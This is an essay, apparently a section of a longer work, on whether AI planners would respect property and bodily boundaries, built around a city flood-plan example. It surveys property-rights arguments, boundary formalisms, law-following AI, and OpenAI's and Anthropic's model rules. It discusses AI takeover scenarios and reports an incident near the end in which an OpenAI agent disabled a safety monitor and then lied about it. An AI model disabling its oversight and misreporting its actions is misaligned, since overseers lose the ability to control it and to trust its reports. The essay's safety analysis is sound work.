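Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives a reason for AIs to leave people's property alone even after human work becomes worthless. He asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would fear being next and would stop working and investing. He points to Russia's economic collapse after the Bolsheviks seized industry and farm produce between 1918 and 1921.

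AIs that owned property would have the same reason for restraint, so Assadi proposes giving them property rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also propose legal rights for AIs to avoid violent conflict. Assadi says that their proposal assumes AIs will want to buy human labour, and that his does not.

Assadi concedes that his argument fails if a single AI quickly surpasses everyone, because it would have nobody else's trust to lose. He thinks there is a 5 to 10% chance of an explosion in AI capability driven by software alone, and otherwise expects AIs to join the human economy gradually. AIs might also coordinate so well that they no longer need property rules, or agree to respect only one another's property. He considers these outcomes unlikely, partly because alliances could include both AIs and people instead of separating them.

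American history is a problem for this argument. When officials took land from Black owners at Bruce's Beach, and property from Japanese Americans during World War II, most other owners kept buying and investing because they didn't expect to be next. If AIs saw humans as a separate group, they could likewise seize human property without expecting to lose their own. Assadi's proposal might reduce that division but wouldn't remove it.

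*On owning galaxies* is much more pessimistic. It responds to people who expect their shares in AI companies to buy them moons and galaxies. It argues that property rights are entries in government databases that last only while somebody has the power to enforce them. Several AIs might agree to respect one another's property, but people wouldn't be parties to that agreement. An AI that honoured contracts could still persuade people to sign everything away. And an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over. *Dos Capital* similarly calls it unwise to expect present property rights to last indefinitely once there is superintelligence, and includes a complaint from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that people assume these rights will last without saying so.

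In a reply to *On owning galaxies*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that property could survive the arrival of powerful AI. He agrees that nobody keeps anything if the AI is misaligned. But he suggests that an AI that followed its developer's written rules, including one against breaking the law, might let existing governments and money continue. His scenario depends on people keeping control of the AI, so it doesn't show that property would protect them if they lost control.

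Even if Thompson and Assadi are right, they explain only why AIs might not take everything. The widow's house is a tiny part of the economy, so taking it to build an embankment would barely reduce what people produce, and it needn't frighten an AI that owned property elsewhere. She would still need a court that could order the AI taking her house to stop.

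## How do proposals for AI, and present AI systems, handle these conflicts?

A court order protects the widow only if the AI obeys it, and she may lose her house before she gets one. Some researchers therefore propose building the restraint into the AI itself. One group starts from an idea close to Carlsmith's, that people have boundaries others shouldn't cross. The group tries to define these boundaries precisely enough for a machine to detect them.

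### A boundary made of information

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between two regions of physical space or of something more abstract, such as a computer network. His examples, collected in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a national border. He doesn't count every rule or custom as a boundary. He also wants to treat boundaries as more basic than preferences. A planner that started from boundaries would only have to find the walls of the widow's house, instead of learning how much she cares about it.

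The mathematical tool for this is the Markov blanket, a layer through which all influence between an inside and an outside has to pass. Let V be the state of whatever is inside, B the state of the layer, and E the state of everything outside. B is a Markov blanket if

P(V, E | B) = P(V | B) × P(E | B).

This means that once you know the state of the layer, you learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Critch's version tracks the inside, the layer and the outside over time. It also separates the part of the layer through which the world affects a person, such as her eyes and ears, from the part through which she affects the world.

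Real boundaries leak, and information theory can measure a leak in bits. Suppose the city's AI tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, gets a drug into the widow's body by a route that bypasses the layer. A blood test would then reveal the result of the toss, even to someone who already knew everything her senses had registered, so the leak is one bit. If the AI showed her the coin instead, she would learn the result through her eyes, and the leak would be zero.

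The leak would also be one bit if the drug were a harmless vitamin. The measure shows that something crossed, but not how much damage it did, much as a cable on a landlord's roof is a taking however little space it occupies. The measure can also miss serious harm. It would show no leak from a stream of messages designed to wear the widow down until she sold, because they would reach her through her eyes and ears. Critch does count an AI's interference with someone's perceptions as a violation if it reduces her ability to decide for herself. But an AI would need a way to tell which messages do that, and the equation doesn't provide one.

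David Dalrymple (davidad) wants to use boundaries in a larger safety proposal. People would keep a very capable AI confined and use it only to produce plans, such as the flood plan, for limited tasks over a limited time. Before carrying out a plan, they would check it against a formal model of the world, including whether it violated anybody's boundaries.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad says his ultimate goal is formal rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, leaving them out of cooperation. He hopes that a short list of forbidden features would be enough to make a catastrophe unlikely, without anyone writing down all of human ethics. The list would leave some good things undone. He expects that boundaries could help prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because a tumour grows inside the patient's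 own boundary, which an AI would have to cross to treat it.

### Why the surgeon needs permission

Dalrymple's own version lacks what he calls a boundary protocol, a way to represent one party opening a boundary to another for a particular purpose. In his example, a patient with a tumour may want a surgeon to cut her open. An AI that simply protected skin from blades would stop the operation, and she would have no way to permit it. He thinks a full theory of these protocols would be better than his present approach, but he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

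Without that theory, the AI couldn't tell a sale from a seizure, because in both cases workers enter a house and take it apart. The difference is whether the owner agreed, what she agreed to, and whether she could have refused. If the resident with the antibodies agrees to one blood test, the AI also has to understand that she hasn't agreed to a year of donations.

Prediction causes a further difficulty. Dalrymple's questioner suggests that other people count as sovereign, from your point of view, only to the extent that you don't know what is going on inside them. If you could scan someone's brain and simulate it, the idea of a boundary would break down. An AI that could predict the lowest price the widow would accept might be in that position. Dalrymple, who says he hasn't thought much about this, tentatively answers that the AI could use boundaries to pick out the humans and then treat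 each of them as a player whose choices count, even if it could model them as background characters in a video game. This approach would at least require the AI to ask the widow for her decision instead of acting on its forecast.

### What a boundary lets through

Pump noise and dirty air are hard cases for this approach because people normally take in sound through their ears and air by breathing. Dalrymple expects clean air and water to need separate rules, which would have to specify how much pollution is too much. A commenter on his discussion of boundaries asks which toxins, and how much of them, you could feed someone before it became a violation. The carbon dioxide in your breath is presumably fine, and perhaps so is a little alcohol.

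That commenter also distinguishes boundaries that almost everyone would draw in the same place, such as skin, from those that depend on local law and custom, such as property lines and town limits. The distinction matters for most of the flood plan, because the physical facts about a garden don't determine whether its owner also controls the air above it, the water beneath it or the right to build on it. The ban on the 300 lots might not cross a boundary in Critch's sense, since nobody enters the land, but it would cost the owners $25.5 million.

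A commenter on the compilation describes a worse loophole. An AI takes over the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. Everyone dies, though the AI hasn't touched anyone. The compiler tentatively replies that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, because people plan their lives around the promises they accept.

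This reply closes the loophole by broadening the definition, which makes it easier for people to describe whatever they want as a boundary. If a broken promise crosses a boundary, then perhaps a disappointed expectation does too. A neighbour who had always enjoyed the view over the river could say that the embankment invades his life, and a developer could say the same about the building ban. Critch tried to prevent this by excluding mere norms and constraints, but a narrower definition allows an AI to do more harm without crossing a boundary.

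A rule about boundaries can also be either a limit on what the AI does or a goal for it to pursue. Dalrymple once described his favourite target as "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". Suppose the only way to stop a flood from bursting into 5,000 homes is to demolish 40 others. An AI forbidden to cross boundaries would leave the 40 standing, but one with the goal of defending boundaries might demolish them, since 40 is less than 5,000. It could also draw the resident's blood by force, because the needle would pierce one person's skin while the disease would invade a thousand bodies. The compiler dislikes how close a rule to "minimize net boundary violations" comes to utilitarianism. Nozick likewise refused to make minimising rights violations a goal.

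I would not conclude that boundaries are useless.

These approaches seem best suited to the clearest cases, such as injecting someone or bulldozing their home, where nearly everyone agrees that a boundary has been crossed and the AI only has to check for consent. They are much less helpful with noise, building bans and neglect.

### Obeying the law as it stands

The commenter who raised local custom suggests that an AI could use the property boundaries the law already protects, partly because governments would find such a system easier to adopt. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues more broadly that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when the people instructing them want them to break it.

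This differs from making the AI's owner pay for the harm it does. Suppose the city could seize the 40 houses without any legal process, and each owner who sued would win $300,000. If only 30% of the owners sued, the city would pay $3.6 million instead of $12 million. An AI that treated the law as a list of prices would recommend the seizure, while one that treated it as a set of duties would refuse even if it was sure that nobody would sue.

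A law-following AI would also use the law to decide who may take property. If a private company told it to clear the houses, it would find no legal authority and stop. If the city told it to, it would look for a statute, a public use, notice to the owners and a way to pay them.

The table compares this approach with a rule against crossing boundaries without consent. The entries are inferences from the cases and definitions, and a court or researcher might disagree with some of them.

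| Loss in the flood plan | No crossing without consent | Obeying existing US law |
|---|---|---|
| 40 houses | The AI leaves them standing | The city may take them if it pays |
| Building ban on 300 lots | Probably allowed, since nobody enters | Probably allowed without payment |
| Noise at 25 homes | Depends on a separate rule for noise | Allowed, perhaps with payment if the burden is peculiar |
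| Antibodies in one resident's blood | The AI doesn't take them | Probably forbidden without a new statute |

The two approaches differ most over the houses. The boundary rule gives each owner a veto, which brings back the holdout problem, while the law lets the city take them at a price many owners would reject.

Existing law has the faults seen in earlier cases. It let a county sell the Pung family's house for far less than it was worth, and it left Vicki Baker to pay for damage that everyone agreed the police had to do. An AI could follow every rule and still choose the cheapest legal procedure, the taking with the smallest compensable loss, or the owners least likely to appeal. No one wrote the rules for a planner that could prepare 10,000 lawful takings overnight, either.

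Courts also disagree about what the law is. The two appeals courts that ruled on police damage in Los Angeles and South Bend gave different reasons for denying payment. An AI that resolved every such doubt in the city's favour could sincerely call itself law-abiding, so it matters a great deal whether it must assume the owner is right until a judge decides otherwise.

### Markets and votes instead of a planner

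In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib rely on institutions rather than on the design of any one AI. They argue that markets under democratic control are the best way to govern even a distant future with very advanced AI and settlements in space. They recall that Marx expected capitalism to end in crisis and failed to foresee how markets and elected governments would respond.

Goldstein and Salib's best argument against a central AI planner is that, although computers can combine far more data than any official could, much of the information an economy needs is in people's heads, in a form they can't easily put into words. Someone may not know what she would accept for her house until a buyer makes a real offer. On a stronger view, which they trace to the economist Friedrich Hayek, the information doesn't exist before she chooses. If so, an AI that read the widow's messages to estimate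 her price would be looking for something that didn't exist yet. This supports making every owner a genuine offer before using force, even if the AI's estimate of the owner's price seems reliable.

They also appeal to the standard economic result that, under certain conditions, competitive markets leave no Pareto improvements for even a perfect AI planner to find. The government could then deal with inequality by moving money between people. But those conditions exclude market failures such as the embankment. Goldstein and Salib recognise that splitting ownership into many small pieces causes holdouts, so they prefer medium-sized holdings. That advice might help on a newly settled planet, but not on a street that already has 40 owners.

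These proposals predict that AI will make bargaining cheaper, but note that hidden information can still cause problems. Mailath and Postlewaite proved that such problems are enough to block a purchase that requires everyone's consent. When the purchase is blocked, the decision goes to voters instead of the market.

Goldstein and Salib give several reasons to trust democracy with it. One is based on a theory about how leaders stay in power. A dictator needs the support of only a few people and can buy it with private favours. An elected leader needs so many supporters that it is cheaper to provide things everyone can use, such as roads and schools. Building an embankment fits this theory, but so does placing the burden of it on very few people. If 200,000 households have one vote each, a leader needs 100,001 votes, and the 40 households whose homes are in the way have 0.02% of the total vote.

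Goldstein and Salib say that rights keep majorities from overwhelming minorities, as the Takings Clause is supposed to do. But they mostly treat rights as part of how markets and democracy work, and give less attention to what should happen when a right and a good project conflict. They also argue that democracy helps correct mistakes, since voters can remove a bad government and reverse its policies, which is valuable when nobody can tell in advance which policies are best. This argument has a similar gap, because voters can't give the widow back a house that the city has demolished. Democracy corrects mistakes best when the AI's plans are reversible, so a planner in a democracy has a reason to prefer a temporary wall to a demolition even when the wall costs more.

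The institutions would have to change too. Goldstein and Salib warn that AIs could easily copy themselves and, if each copy had a vote, outnumber other voters in an election. The people in the 40 houses would then be an even smaller minority.

### The rules OpenAI writes for its models

AI companies already have to decide how their systems should treat people who aren't their customers. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI issued a new edition on October 29, 2026, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The edition has five main values: care, honesty and transparency, respect for human agency, minimising harm, and being faithful to what people intend. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people a model's work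 affects, and minimising harm includes considering foreseeable consequences.

Those phrases would cover the 40 households, but their force depends on who can override them. The rules form a chain of command. Root rules are at the top, and nobody can change them in a conversation. OpenAI's instructions come next, then those of the developer who builds a product with the model, then the user's. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

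In the flood plan, the city is the developer or the user, and the owners are neither. The previous edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), had a root rule on side effects, under which the model should prefer methods that are easy to reverse and that disrupt people as little as possible, including people who aren't using it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the new edition moves this rule down to the user's level. A city official could therefore tell the model to disregard disruption to residents, unless a firmer rule applied. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he mentions that, according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference given what users could already do.

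The firmer rules do protect some of what is at stake. OpenAI's "red-line" principles, which the new edition leaves unchanged, forbid using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz also reports that the new edition puts more emphasis on root rules against exposing private information and breaking applicable laws. A model that followed these rules shouldn't search the widow's private messages to estimate the price she would accept, but it could still help with a lawful taking.

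The 2025 edition also limited appeals to a greater good. A model could consider OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity when interpreting its rules, but it could act directly for humanity's benefit only if told to. A user's claim that thousands of people would otherwise die did not permit it to reinterpret a higher rule. If two root rules conflicted, it was to do nothing.

These provisions would stop a model from becoming a collective optimizer on its own initiative. They protect the owners less once the city has asked for a plan that maximises everyone's welfare, because the model would then be following an instruction. Like a side constraint, the rule about claims of mass death would stop an official who invented an epidemic to get the resident's blood, but it could also lead a model to refuse during a real epidemic.

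OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* gives a reason for this deference to instructions. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people. That is a good reason for a company to be modest, but deference leaves those questions to the people giving instructions, who in the flood plan work for the city.

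According to one passage in the new edition, the model should help users reconsider choices they might regret, but should not treat its prediction of what someone would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". The passage doesn't cover the widow, because she isn't the user. It would help the owners if it applied to them, since a forecast that she would sell for $430,000 is no more a decision than a forecast that a user would want to delete an angry email.

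### Anthropic's constitution

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, which sets out what its Claude models should value. The version published in January 2026 also includes a few hard constraints, which forbid Claude from, for example, helping to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people or helping someone seize illegitimate control over society. Claude isn't supposed to weigh these constraints against anything else. They limit only what Claude itself may do, much like Nozick's side constraints.

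Taking a house for an embankment falls far short of any of them, so Claude would have to use judgement. Anthropic asks it to consider, among other things, how severe and reversible a harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether those people have consented. Severity, reversibility and consent all favour the widow. The number of people affected counts against her, since she is one person and the flood threatens thousands. Considering numbers could also lead a planner to view a burden more favourably because it falls on only 40 households, although the *Armstrong* principle treats that concentration as a reason for concern.

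Both companies therefore reserve their fixed limits mainly for extreme or unlawful acts, and leave most ordinary conflicts between a few people and many to instructions or judgement. That may be sensible for a chatbot, which can't demolish buildings, but the ordinary conflicts matter most for an AI that runs a city's land register and building contracts.

### One person against many, in the laboratory

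If such cases are left to a model's judgement, it matters how models judge. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and a representative US sample of 285 people. The models chose more altruistically than the people did in dilemmas that set a person's own interest against the common good. When breaking a moral rule would produce a better overall result, the models showed a stronger preference than the people for doing nothing.

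A preference for inaction might not reliably protect the 40 households, because a second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. Such a model might answer "no" when asked whether the city should clear the houses, and "no" again when asked whether the city should leave them standing. An official could therefore get a particular recommendation by choosing how to word the question. A third study found the same biases in everyday dilemmas taken from an internet forum, and a fourth suggested that the biases came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

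*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas, first alone and then in groups of two or three that discussed them. When the dilemma was whether to harm someone directly to benefit others, the models found the harm more acceptable after a group discussion. Human groups have shown a similar shift. If a city asked several AIs to discuss a plan together, the group could therefore be more willing to sacrifice the resident with the antibodies than any of its members would be alone.

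All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. The dilemmas are also a poor guide to forced sales, because a choice about whether to kill or injure someone usually leaves no room for compensation or a detour. A better test for a city planner would describe the same house and flood many times, varying one thing at a time, such as the payment, the number of people protected, the cost of a detour, or whether the owner had refused for money or from attachment. It should also include both forms of each question, whether to take the house and whether to leave it. If the recommendation changed with the wording but not with the cost of the detour, the city would know not to rely on it.

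### What models do when nobody is asking

Even consistent answers would be weak evidence of how an AI would act. *SpecEval* (2025) checked models against their developers' published rules and found significant gaps. Constantin reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Model Spec. A week before publishing it, the company disclosed an incident in which an OpenAI agent took out a safety monitor and then denied it.

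The agent gave a false account of what it had done, so anyone who relied on asking it would have been misled. A planner with the same fault could explain the *Armstrong* principle perfectly to the widow and still schedule the demolition. A city therefore shouldn't treat an AI's good answers in an interview as proof that it will respect the owners.

A city can instead limit what the AI is able to do. The *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* describes the work of Mark Miller, a computer security researcher who designs systems in which each program can access only what it needs, with cryptography enforcing the limits. OpenAI's 2025 rules similarly asked for each complex task to have an agreed scope that lists the tools a model may use, the most it may spend and when it must stop. The AI that draws the embankment's route needs maps, flood records and construction costs, but not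 the widow's medical file or the power to transfer title to her house or order its demolition. Those powers could stay with people who act only after an owner has agreed or a court has ruled, so that her house wouldn't depend on how the AI weighed her claim.
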